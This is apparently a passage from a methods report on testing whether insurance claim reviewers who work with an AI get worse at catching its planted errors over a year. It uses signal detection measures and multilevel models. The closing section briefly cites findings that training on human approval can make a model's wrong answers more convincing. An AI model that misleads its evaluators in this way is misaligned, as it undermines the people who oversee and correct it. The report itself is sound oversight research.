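- Standard error = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 4.9 percentage points

If the insurer treats two waves as independent, the standard error of the change between them is 4.9 × √2, or 6.9 points. A real change has to be about 2.8 times that, or about 19 points, for the insurer to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If detection fell from 60% to 50%, the insurer would probably find no significant change.

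Planting more errors helps, but only up to a point, because they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having just 40 people. Comparing each reviewer with their own earlier score removes much of that uncertainty. The last column of this table assumes that reviewers' underlying detection rates at the two waves have a correlation of 0.7:

| Planted errors per reviewer at each wave | Smallest reliable change, waves treated as independent | Smallest reliable change, same people compared |
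|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 points | 16 points |
| 8 | 17 points | 12 points |
| 20 | 15 points | 10 points |

More errors and repeated measures work best together. With only four errors, chance dominates each person's score, so comparing people with themselves gains little.

An intraclass correlation of 0.2 is a cautious assumption, because it implies that reviewers' underlying detection rates have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, much more than the 12 points assumed earlier for practice effects. The insurer should replace this assumption with an estimate from its own pilot, which would have to give each reviewer several errors. It should not analyze the responses as if each came from a different person. In a simulation by Lijo with 16 workers doing 15 tasks each, 95% confidence intervals calculated without accounting for which worker gave each response contained the true value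 only 88% of the time.

The insurer also has to compare the change among AI users with the change in the solo group, which is uncertain too. With 40 reviewers in each group, the smallest difference it could reliably detect is about 14 points with 20 errors per test and 22 points with four. It can therefore expect to detect a 20-point loss with 20 errors per test but could easily miss it with four. Reliably detecting a ten-point loss with 20 errors per test would take about 75 reviewers in each group.

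## Scoring noticing, locating and correcting separately

A reviewer who sends back a faulty draft may not know what is wrong with it, and one who does know may still fix it badly. If the insurer records only whether the final decision is right, it can't tell these failures apart from simply missing the error. It should therefore score three outcomes for every planted error:

- **Noticed:** the reviewer judges the draft to be wrong.
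- **Located:** the reviewer points to the actual mistake.
- **Corrected:** the reviewer puts the mistake right without adding another.

The detection rate covers only noticing. The share of errors that reviewers correct depends on all three steps:

Share corrected = share noticed × share located, given noticed × share corrected, given located

If reviewers notice 80% of the errors, locate 75% of those they notice and correct 75% of those they locate, they correct 45% of all the errors (0.80 × 0.75 × 0.75). The locating and correcting rates are conditional, so each is based only on the errors that reached that step. A few reviewers may discard the draft and decide the claim from scratch, reaching the right payment without finding the mistake. The insurer should count those cases separately.

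People who are about equally accurate at noticing errors can differ widely in the later steps. In *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024), two doctors checked clinical notes written by people, some with an inserted error. They said whether each note contained an error, picked the faulty sentence and wrote a correction. On real hospital notes, their verdicts on whether there was an error were right 76% and 77% of the time. But when a faulty note counted only if the doctor also picked the right sentence, the scores were 42% and 71%. In about a third of all notes, the first doctor correctly reported an error but chose the wrong sentence. On notes adapted from exam questions, the same doctor's score dropped by less than five points, so the difficulty of locating errors depended heavily on the material.

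### Recording each outcome

The insurer can record noticing with two buttons, "approve" and "send back". It should save this verdict before asking anything else, because a request to mark the mistake may prompt a second, more careful reading. Having to mark the mistake also makes sending a draft back more work than approving it, which could tempt a tired reviewer to approve a doubtful draft. Asking for a one-sentence reason after every verdict, including approvals, would reduce the difference in effort.

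To record whether reviewers can locate an error, the insurer can ask them to highlight the faulty passage. It then needs a rule for how closely the highlight must match the planted error. The rule shouldn't require an exact match, since even trained people disagree about where an error begins and ends. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), people marking errors in translations reached an overlap score of at most 0.51, where 1 means they marked identical text.

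Suppose the planted error is a 12-word statement and a reviewer highlights the whole 48-word paragraph around it. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes two rules that would treat this differently. One gives full credit if the two passages share a single character. The other gives credit in proportion to the overlap, so the reviewer gets full marks for covering the error but only 25% for precision, because 12 of the 48 highlighted words belong to it. A third rule, which *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT* uses for outlines that readers drew on scans, requires a Dice score of at least 0.5:

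Dice score = 2 × shared words / (highlighted words + error words) = 24 / 60 = 0.40

The reviewer would fail under this rule, despite having found the right paragraph.

A more generous rule also gives more credit for guessing. Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, showed 12 experienced mammogram readers single images for a quarter of a second or a full second, then asked whether there was a mass and where. When the breast tissue was dense and the image appeared for only a quarter of a second, readers who had correctly reported a mass clicked on it 10.8% of the time. Allowing a margin around the mass raised this to 20.4%, but also raised the score expected from random clicking from 4.4% to 9.1%. The insurer should choose its rule before the study and report the score expected from random highlighting.

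The insurer could sensibly accept a highlight that includes the faulty statement and stays within its paragraph, provided the reviewer's reason describes the right problem. An omission has no faulty statement to highlight, so when a draft approves "water damage to kitchen and basement" and leaves out the river, the insurer could accept any reason that mentions the river or the flood exclusion, wherever the reviewer puts the mark.

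The layout of a draft also affects how easily people locate mistakes. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, gave 50 people short AI solutions in six formats, some with one planted error. People picked the faulty step 95.5% of the time when the solution simply went step by step, but only 57.1% of the time when it began with a separate plan. These figures are rough because only some participants saw each format with an error. Still, the insurer should keep the layout of its test drafts the same in every wave, even if its AI starts presenting drafts differently at work.

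A correction can be right even if its wording differs from the model answer. In one of Ben Abacha and colleagues' examples, a doctor wrote "X-linked agammaglobulinemia" where the model answer had "Bruton agammaglobulinemia", another name for the same disease. A score based on matching words would mark the doctor down. The insurer can check the payment automatically and have two experts judge the rest of the correction. The experts should see the claim file and the correct draft, but not the reviewer's group, the draft's label or the date of the test. Rating all four waves together in random order after month 12 would keep the experts' standards from drifting between waves.

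The insurer also has to decide how to handle reviewers who ask the AI to correct an error. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a team of AI agents at an X-ray facility. The person detected 12% of the agents' errors in two experiments and 26% in a third, but rarely fixed them. In one case, the person saw that measurement positions stayed on a 0.05 mm grid although the minimum step was 0.01 mm, and an agent then corrected the code. If the insurer's reviewers normally ask for a new draft, the test should let them do so and save the request. A request that says "The basement water came from the river" shows that the reviewer located the error, but a good second draft from the AI doesn't show that the reviewer could have corrected it alone.

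### Objections for the wrong reason

In the false-cause version of the $12,000 water claim, the draft blames the burst pipe for water that came from the river and pays $11,500 instead of $8,500. Reviewers might respond in several ways:

| Response | Noticed | Located | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves the draft | No | No | No |
| Sends it back because "the payment seems high" | Yes | No | No |
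| Sends it back because the $500 deduction is supposedly missing | Yes | No | No |
| Rejects the basement damage but pays $9,000, forgetting the deduction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rejects the basement damage and pays $8,500 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The reviewer in the third row gave the right verdict for a false reason. If this reviewer changed the draft, they would deduct another $500 and still pay for flood damage. Their response also doesn't show whether they know the flood exclusion, which the error was supposed to test. The response should count toward noticing but not as a full catch.

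*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls a rejection a "right-reason hit" if it names the requirement that the faulty recommendation violates. In the paper's experiment, 98% of correct rejections met this standard, but the reviewers were AI models that were always given the evidence against each faulty recommendation. The method is still useful for studying people. Two human annotators, who did not know which model or condition each response came from, sorted 103 of the stated reasons for rejecting correct recommendations and agreed closely (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement).

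A list of possible reasons can help show whether people know what is wrong, and it takes less effort to score. Lim and colleagues' participants chose the type of error from five options, only two of which the researchers had planted. The other three helped identify people who were suspicious without knowing why. The insurer could offer a similar list, but it should appear only after reviewers have given their verdict and written reason, because it might suggest problems they would not have thought of themselves.

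Some objections without a location are lucky guesses. Suppose a reviewer objects to 12 of 20 faulty drafts and also to 10% of the correct ones. If this reviewer truly noticed only errors they could locate, and otherwise objected at random 10% of the time, they would have noticed about 11 errors and guessed one:

11.1 + 0.10 × (20 − 11.1) = 12

If the reviewer in fact failed to locate four of the 12, luck probably doesn't explain all four, and some may be real but vague suspicions. Carrigan and colleagues used the same reasoning to test earlier claims that radiologists can sense a cancer without knowing where it is. On the difficult images, they found no more of these cases than lucky guesses would produce.

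### Where programmers lose silent errors

*Looks Fine to Me* gives the most detailed account of how people who check AI work fail to correct an error. Its main experiment included 36 people who could program in Python, most of them at an intermediate level. Each completed six short tasks with an AI coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced correct code for one task, silently faulty code for another and visibly faulty code for the third. The silently faulty code passed the same automatic checks as the correct code, while the visibly faulty code failed them and a comment explained the problem. Participants were warned in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

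In one task, the code had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's faulty version silently ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this. A programmer who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a nonzero balance when it should have been zero.

The researchers used the programmers' messages, test runs and edits to trace what happened in 71 cases with a silent error:

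| Stage reached | Cases | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Received silently faulty code | 71 | |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 | 56% |
| Produced evidence that revealed the error | 35 | 88% |
| Recognized the error | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Programmers fixed two more errors by other routes, such as reading and editing the code directly, for a total of 28 (39%). More errors were missed at the first step than at any later one. In six cases, people relied on the automatic checks alone, and in 23 they did only something generic, such as asking the agent to check its own work. Five people ran a sensible test aimed at the wrong risk, and in another five cases the evidence was on the screen but the programmer didn't see what it meant.

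Programmers had more trouble noticing errors than correcting them, since they fixed 26 of the 30 errors they recognized. The study did not score locating separately. Its measurements of the early stages are also partly guesswork, because a programmer who read the code carefully without typing left little record of doing so.

People fixed 18 of 35 errors in the second round, up from 10 of 36 in the first. More of their checks were relevant (63%, up from 50%), and they got better at recognizing an error when the evidence revealed one (19 of 20 cases, up from 11 of 15). They didn't check more often, since over 90% did something beyond the automatic checks in both rounds. Between the rounds, the researchers had shown everyone their results, and one programmer said that failing a task made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Feedback may therefore account for much of the gain.

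Nine of 12 people fixed the ignored refund, the easiest silent error, and one of 12 fixed the hardest, which merged back-to-back gym classes. Programming skill made a difference, but experience with AI agents did not. Beginners fixed 16.7% of silent errors, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these percentages are imprecise.

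The experiment also suggests that an obvious error makes people more careful, but only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) when these came immediately after visibly faulty code, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the two sequences contained different tasks, so the real difference could be much smaller. Overall, people did about equally well on silent errors before and after visibly faulty code (39% and 40%). The insurer can guard against this effect by varying the order of drafts between reviewers, which is especially useful if the test keeps a few easy errors.

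### Ratings of agreement and revisions

A rating scale can record doubts that a choice between "approve" and "send back" does not capture. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested this in *EduPanel* with 12 people who had teaching experience. The participants reviewed an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and explanations, rated how far they agreed with each one and could revise their own scores. Dong and colleagues had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, which gave them 26 usable planted errors.

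The experts' agreement averaged 2.73 out of 5 for the planted errors and 3.85 for correct scores. Dong and colleagues summarize the difference with the area under the curve (AUC), which was 0.77. This means that a randomly chosen rating of a planted error has a 77% chance of being lower than a randomly chosen rating of a correct score, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 50%. *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task* describes a stricter version for medical images that also accounts for whether the reader found the right location.

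A detection rate, unlike the AUC, depends on where researchers draw the line between agreeing and objecting. Dong and colleagues counted a rating of 1 or 2 as a catch. By that standard, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off, the largest error possible (a 5 in place of a 1, or the reverse).

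The experts revised their own earlier scores in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases with a correct AI score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognize a problem without changing their ratings. But the 21% doesn't measure how often experts corrected the AI, because an expert who had already given the right score had nothing to change after seeing a wrong one from the AI. To measure correction, the insurer should make reviewers responsible for the draft itself, so that any error they leave in it goes through.

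### Same correction rate, different weakness

Suppose the insurer's AI users and the reviewers who check colleagues' drafts both corrected 72% of planted errors at month 0. A year later, both groups correct 45%. With 40 reviewers and 20 errors each, there are 800 chances to catch an error in each group:

| | Both groups, month 0 | AI users, month 12 | Reviewers of colleagues' drafts, month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
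| Noticed | 640 (80%) | 400 (50%) | 640 (80%) |
| Located, given noticed | 608 (95%) | 380 (95%) | 480 (75%) |
| Corrected, given located | 576 (95%) | 360 (95%) | 360 (75%) |
| Corrected overall | 72% | 45% | 45% |

The AI users still handle errors well once they notice them. They have probably stopped looking closely or considering what a draft should contain. The other group objects to as many faulty drafts as before but more often can't say what is wrong or what the right decision would be. This group seems more likely to have forgotten the policy rules.

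Retraining would suit the reviewers of colleagues' drafts, while the AI users might benefit more from having to form a view of the claim before they see the draft. If reviewers can pass drafts they doubt to a specialist, those checking colleagues' work may still keep 80% of the errors from reaching customers, but nobody will recheck the 400 drafts that the AI users approved.

However, the AI users' 95% rates may overstate how well they can locate and correct errors. At month 12 they noticed only 400 errors, probably the easier ones, which are also easier to locate and correct. They may have forgotten the rules behind the 240 errors they no longer notice. Comparing the two groups' conditional rates directly is therefore risky, even though random assignment made the groups similar at the start.

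To deal with this, the insurer can compare the groups only on errors that nearly everyone in both groups noticed. It can also add a short exercise after the month 12 test, in which everyone corrects new drafts with the faulty passage already highlighted. Suppose AI users correct 90% of the highlighted errors and the other group corrects 70%. Since nobody had to notice the errors first, this would confirm that the AI users still know the rules. If the AI users also corrected only 70%, their high conditional rates would have hidden a loss of knowledge.

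### Time and confidence

Time and confidence are easy to record, but neither can replace a test with known errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent error and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time went into making the fix, so the difference doesn't show that checking for longer helps people catch more errors.

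*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programmers noticed errors without asking them to fix any. The study showed 86 programmers short AI-written statements of what must be true of a program's output. They accurately judged 74% of the correct statements and 49% of the incorrect ones. They took 123 seconds on average when they recognized an incorrect statement and 97 seconds when they accepted one. For correct statements, the time hardly differed between right and wrong judgments. Careful checking may help people find errors, but people may also slow down because they have already found something suspicious.

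The insurer should measure the time to the verdict, excluding time spent marking and correcting. If AI users notice fewer errors and their time per draft falls from 20 minutes to 12, they are probably checking less. If they notice fewer errors but still take 20 minutes, lost knowledge becomes a more likely explanation. Practice also makes people faster, so the insurer should compare any change in time with the change in the other groups. It should also keep very fast approvals in the data. Kaufman and Murali's team removed responses that took less than 20 seconds as implausibly rushed. That is reasonable in an online survey, but an insurance reviewer who approves a draft in 15 seconds is showing the behavior the study needs to detect.

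Confidence is an even weaker guide. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they failed to fix a silent error. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded, and their ratings did not become noticeably more accurate after they saw their first-round results. Kaufman and Murali also found average confidence of about 4 out of 5 whether people were right or wrong. Incomplete explanations raised confidence compared with no explanation, but did not make people more accurate. A reviewer may therefore become much worse at catching an AI's errors after a year of working with it, yet feel as sure as ever.

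Confidence ratings are still worth collecting because missing an error is more dangerous when the reviewer is confident. A reviewer who approves a faulty draft with a confidence of 2 might ask a colleague for a second opinion at work. The insurer could report the share of missed errors in which the reviewer approved the draft with a confidence of 4 or 5, and check whether that share rises over the year.

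Asking how thoroughly people checked may be a little more informative. Sixteen of the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed one silent error and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the one they fixed. People who generally gave themselves high ratings did not spend more time checking than others, so the insurer should compare each reviewer only with their own earlier ratings. Even then, people may rate their checking as more thorough because they found an error. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably distinguished the errors people fixed from those they missed.

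## Telling the ability to spot errors from general suspicion

A reviewer who sends back every draft has a perfect detection rate. Milder suspicion can also raise the rate, but is harder to recognize. If a reviewer's detection rate rises from 70% to 80%, they may have become better at spotting errors or may just be sending back more drafts. Likewise, a fall could mean that they have become worse at spotting errors or are just sending back fewer drafts.

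Researchers ran into this problem with Bad News, an online game in which players learn six common misinformation tricks by using them to win followers. People rated fake headlines as less reliable after playing, and researchers in early studies took this as a sign that the game worked. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) describe in *Re-examining the bad news game* how two of them reanalyzed the data, taking the ratings of true headlines into account. In all but two cases, players had become more suspicious of news in general but no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

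### Two numbers instead of one

The reanalysis used signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose applying it to people who oversee AI.

The theory assumes that every draft leaves the reviewer with some amount of suspicion. Wrong drafts arouse more of it on average, but some look fine and some correct drafts look odd, so the two kinds overlap. The reviewer sends a draft back if the suspicion passes a threshold. Sending back a wrong draft is a hit, and sending back a correct one is a false alarm. If H is the share of wrong drafts the reviewer sends back and F is the share of correct ones, then:

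d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Spreadsheets include this function.

Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the average suspicion a reviewer feels toward wrong drafts and toward correct ones. It is 0 for someone who can't tell them apart, including a reviewer who sends everything back. The criterion, c, is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer objects, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. A reviewer with a positive c needs a lot of evidence before objecting, while one with a negative c objects readily.

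Comparing values of c across studies requires knowing how each study codes its responses. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct AI advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. With that coding, someone who rarely objects has a low c instead of a high one.

A rate of 0% or 100% makes z infinite. One common remedy is to add 0.5 each to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 each to the numbers of wrong and correct drafts. Hautus (1995) simulated thousands of experiments in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* and found this remedy generally less biased than the other common one, which adjusts only the extreme rates. Researchers should apply the first remedy to every reviewer, including those without extreme rates.

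### The same fall with two different causes

Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors at month 0 and wrongly rejects 6 of 60 correct drafts:

- H = 14.5 / 21 = 0.690, so z(H) = 0.497
- F = 6.5 / 61 = 0.107, so z(F) = −1.245
- d′ = 0.497 + 1.245 = 1.74
- c = −½ (0.497 − 1.245) = 0.37

At month 12, the reviewer catches only 10 of 20 errors. What this means depends on the false alarms:

| | Errors caught | Correct drafts rejected | d′ | c |
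|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 14 of 20 | 6 of 60 | 1.74 | 0.37 |
| Month 12, with fewer false alarms | 10 of 20 | 2 of 60 | 1.74 | 0.87 |
| Month 12, with as many false alarms as before | 10 of 20 | 6 of 60 | 1.25 | 0.62 |

If the reviewer raises two false alarms, they can still tell wrong drafts from correct ones as well as before and are only less ready to object. If they raise six, their ability to tell wrong drafts from correct ones has declined.

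In the bottom row, c also rises, even though the reviewer rejects just as many correct drafts as before. This is because c measures how far the threshold is from the midpoint between the average suspicion aroused by correct drafts and by wrong ones. The wrong drafts now arouse less suspicion, so the midpoint has moved down, while the threshold has stayed where it was relative to the correct drafts. The insurer should therefore not read every rise in c as a separate change in attitude.

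Simpler scores, such as the detection rate minus the false alarm rate or the percentage of correct verdicts, still mix ability with readiness to object (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*). With two false alarms at month 12, the difference between the two rates falls from 60 points at month 0 to 47, although d′ has not changed.

The distinction affects what an employer should do. Stanislaw and Todorov note that factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because they become less ready to call an item faulty. Remedies for this would fail if the inspectors were instead getting worse at seeing faults.

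A lower d′ does not prove that a reviewer has forgotten anything. A reviewer who stops opening the claim file has less evidence about each draft, so d′ falls just as it would if they had forgotten the flood exclusion. Complacency can therefore affect d′ as well as c. The insurer still needs the claims that reviewers handle without AI to tell forgetting from careless reading.

Some evidence suggests that AI can shift people's criterion without affecting their sensitivity. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people decide whether a given theme was present among 16 words. Some got no help, and others got various kinds of help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw the AI's recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Their c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower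 than that of people without AI. People who explored the evidence with AI support but got no recommendation showed no clear shift.

Participants who already knew more about this kind of puzzle had a higher d′ but about the same criterion. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, which goes too far because they studied lay people solving word puzzles. Participants scored a hit by finding a theme, not by catching an AI error, so the direction of the shift doesn't carry over to the insurer's reviewers.

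### Correct drafts that look wrong

The false alarm rate is informative only if the correct drafts give reviewers some reason to object. If every correct draft is routine and every wrong one contains something unusual, a reviewer can get a high d′ by rejecting whatever looks unusual, without knowing the policy rules. Peh and colleagues recommend placing true but surprising statements beside the errors. They count candidates as skilled only if they catch the errors and leave the correct content alone.

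The insurer could include a draft that pays for water damage during a week of floods, in a case where the file shows that a pipe burst two days before the river rose. Another draft might pay a late claim from a customer who was in hospital, because the policy gives such customers extra time. A reviewer who knows the rules and reads the file should approve both.

The Bad News studies show how the choice of correct items can go wrong. One of the two apparent successes used true headlines that had been widely reported. People rated them as almost perfectly reliable before playing, so the test couldn't properly show whether the game had changed how well they told true from false. Conversely, *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* warns that if people already doubt the true items and believe the false ones, a general rise in suspicion can look like a benefit. The insurer should therefore pilot its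 surprising drafts and drop any that nobody or nearly everybody rejects.

The other apparent success was a study of 1,002 people in India, who all saw one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated it with 150 Indian participants but swapped the two sets for about half of them. They found no significant improvement in telling true from false and no significant change in suspicion. The later headlines in the original study may have been easier to judge. The insurer should therefore rotate the correct drafts along with the faulty ones when it rotates its four test versions.

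Reviewers could also score well by letting another AI do the checking. In trials by Peh and colleagues, an AI model that received a faulty draft and its source corrected all the errors in all 15 runs. They call the success rate of the best effortless strategy, such as pasting everything into a chatbot, the item's "AI floor":

Chance of passing = floor + (1 − floor) × chance that the person can do it

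With a floor of 50%, a question of medium difficulty for the test-taker gives only a third as much information about their skill as it would with no floor, so a test would need three times as many questions. Showing with 95% confidence that a floor is below 10% takes 29 runs with no successes. The insurer should run this check on its own drafts or block other AI tools during the test. If reviewers normally use a second AI at work, the insurer could allow one, but d′ would then describe the reviewer and the AI together.

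Peh and colleagues work for an institute that is developing their test commercially, and they have tried its grading only on simulated candidates. Their argument for surprising items is sound without data from real candidates, but nobody yet knows how well the test measures people.

### When objecting less is sensible

The best criterion depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula, which can be simplified by counting only the extra cost of each mistake compared with the right decision:

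β = (correct drafts / wrong drafts) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed error)

*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the step from β to the criterion:

Best c = ln β / d′

Suppose a missed error costs the insurer $3,000 and a needless rejection costs $150 in staff time. For a reviewer with a d′ of 1.74, the results are:

| Drafts with an error | Best c | Errors caught | Correct drafts rejected |
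|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −1.09 | 98% | 59% |
| 5% | −0.03 | 82% | 20% |
| 1% | 0.92 | 48% | 4% |

The reviewer whose c rose from 0.37 to 0.87 may therefore have made a good or a bad change, depending on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI still gets 5% of drafts wrong, the reviewer now misses 25 of the 50 errors in every 1,000 drafts instead of 15, which costs another $30,000 and saves only about $9,500 in needless rejections. If the AI's error rate has fallen to 1%, the same shift saves the insurer a net $3,900 or so per 1,000 drafts. People doing search tasks also become less willing to report a target when targets are rare, so the insurer should expect some shift of this kind if its AI improves.

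A shift that saves money overall can still do harm. The calculation assigns every error the same cost, but a reviewer who objects less may let through a rare error that ruins a customer.

Sensitivity also affects the best criterion. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) make a general case for studying payoffs and perceptual uncertainty together in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*. In the insurer's case, if 1% of drafts were wrong and d′ fell to 1.25, the best c would rise from 0.92 to about 1.28. Reviewers whose suspicions have become less reliable should act on fewer of them when errors are rare. A loss of ability can therefore lead to a sensible change in criterion.

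### Where the method struggles

With 20 errors and 60 correct drafts, the change in one reviewer's d′ between two tests has a standard error of about 0.5, as large as the fall from 1.74 to 1.25. Averaging over 40 reviewers reduces this error to about 0.08, but real differences in how much reviewers change will add to the uncertainty in the average.

When false alarms are rare, a single one can change d′ substantially. A reviewer who catches 5 of 20 errors has a d′ of 1.76 with no false alarms and 1.33 with one. In Hautus's simulations, the correction always made the average d′ too low, especially with few trials and extreme criteria. If the AI users come to approve nearly everything, their measured d′ may therefore fall even if they have lost no ability. Comparing them with the solo group won't remove this bias if the solo group's criterion has stayed the same.

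The formulas also assume that suspicion follows a normal curve and varies equally for wrong and correct drafts. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal variation particularly doubtful, and researchers can't test it with yes-or-no verdicts. Planted errors range from glaring to nearly invisible, so suspicion probably varies more among wrong drafts. Suppose its standard deviation is 1.5 times as large for wrong drafts, and a reviewer goes from catching 75% of errors with 16% false alarms to catching 57% with 4%. A stricter threshold for calling a draft wrong could explain both drops without any change in ability, but the formula would show d′ rising from 1.67 to 1.92. A rise of that size could hide half of a real 0.5 drop in d′.

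When a reviewer checks a long document, such as a 20-page report, it is unclear what to divide the false alarms by, because they could object to any of several hundred statements. One solution is to choose perhaps 30 statements in advance, six of them wrong, and ask for a verdict on each. But this tells the reviewer where to look, so it tests less of their ability to notice errors on their own. Verdicts on the same report also tend to be related, because someone who misunderstands one page may misjudge everything that depends on it. Peh and colleagues advise treating questions that share a document as a single unit.

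In open-ended review, people often comment without giving a verdict. A remark such as "Have we checked the river level?" might be an objection or just a note. The insurer could ask at the end of each review whether the reviewer would release the payment, and calculate d′ from the answers. If it can't ask, reporting the share of errors the comments identify and the number of unfounded objections per document is better than trying to calculate d′ from the comments.

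### Using confidence ratings

Ratings give more information than a yes or no. After each verdict, the insurer could ask how sure the reviewer is, and then count objections in several ways. The reviewer from the worked example might produce these results at month 0:

| What counts as an objection | Errors caught | Correct drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Only drafts the reviewer is sure are wrong | 8 of 20 (40%) | 1 of 60 (2%) |
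| Every draft sent back | 14 of 20 (70%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Drafts sent back, plus those approved with doubts | 17 of 20 (85%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |

Plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate for each row gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Dong and colleagues reported the same AUC for EduPanel. Stanislaw and Todorov note that straight lines usually make the area somewhat too small, and recommend fitting a smooth curve.

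A reviewer who only becomes less ready to object moves along the curve. In the worked example, catching 50% of errors with 3% false alarms is close to the month 0 curve, while catching 50% with 10% false alarms is well below it. Researchers can also use the ratings to check the assumption of equal variation by converting both rates to z-scores and plotting them. If the assumption holds, the points should lie on a line with a slope of about 1. A flatter line means suspicion varies more among the wrong drafts than among the correct ones.

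This works even if reviewers are poorly calibrated, as long as they tend to rate wrong drafts as more suspicious than correct ones. But if they are almost equally sure of every verdict, the ratings add little to the verdicts.

The insurer could also avoid the criterion altogether by showing reviewers the correct and faulty versions of a draft side by side and asking which is wrong. If the assumptions hold, a d′ of 1.74 corresponds to 89% correct choices and a d′ of 1.25 to 81%. Because reviewers know that one version is wrong, this exercise can only supplement the main test.

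### Analyzing every verdict in one model

Calculating one d′ from a whole group's verdicts can make ability seem to decline when it hasn't. Suppose two reviewers both have a d′ of 2, but one has a c of 0 and the other 1.5. Their combined verdicts give a d′ of only about 1.6. If the AI users' criteria diverge over the year, the group's d′ will fall even if everyone spots errors as well as before.

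A multilevel model avoids this by estimating each reviewer's criterion and sensitivity together with the group averages. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024) recommend this approach for research on lie detection in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, because percentages of correct judgments can mix accuracy with bias. The basic equation restates the two formulas:

z(chance of objecting) = −c + d′ × x

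Here x is ½ for a wrong draft and −½ for a correct one. The insurer then lets c and d′ vary by group and month. The effect of AI use on ability is the change in d′ among AI users minus the change in d′ in the solo group, and the effect on readiness to object is the same comparison for c.

*Metacognition for Spelling in Higher Education Students with Dyslexia* applies a model of this kind to ratings from 200 students, with and without dyslexia, of how certain they were that words were spelled correctly. An overall difference between the groups' ratings indicates different criteria, while a difference in how strongly the ratings depend on whether a word is misspelled indicates different ability. The model handles three levels of certainty by estimating two thresholds instead of one, so the insurer could also use it with confidence ratings.

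These models also help when each person provides little data. *Recognizing affiliation in colaughter and cospeech*, a study of whether listeners can tell friends from strangers, explains that each person's estimate draws on everyone's responses, so a reviewer with no false alarms gets a plausible value without the added half counts. The models can also allow for some drafts attracting more objections than others. But they pull the estimates for unusual reviewers toward the average, so managers should not use those estimates to decide who needs retraining.

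## Telling reviewer decline from errors that have become harder to spot

Reviewers' d′ can fall because they got worse at checking or because the wrong drafts now look more like correct ones. In a year-long study, the insurer will probably update its AI at least once, and the new version may make fewer, subtler and better-written mistakes. Reviewers whose skill hasn't changed may then catch a smaller share of them.

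The detection rate can fall even if no individual error gets harder to spot. Suppose the AI makes 100 errors a month, 50 easy and 50 hard, and reviewers catch 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, or 60 in total. If an update removes 40 of the easy errors, reviewers catch 24 of the remaining 60, and the detection rate drops from 60% to 40%. Yet the reviewers are no worse at catching either kind of error, and they miss 36 errors instead of 40.

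The insurer's four test versions avoid this problem because their errors stay the same all year. But the longer the study runs, the less those errors may resemble the current AI's mistakes.

### Are newer models' errors harder to catch?

There are several reasons to expect AI errors to become harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing. According to *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025), stronger models make fewer low-level mistakes, so more of the remaining errors are faults of logic and meaning. People evaluating AI answers in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which a more fluent model can supply whether or not its answer is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues, without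 measuring it, that errors in AI-written safety research will be harder to identify than those in human work.

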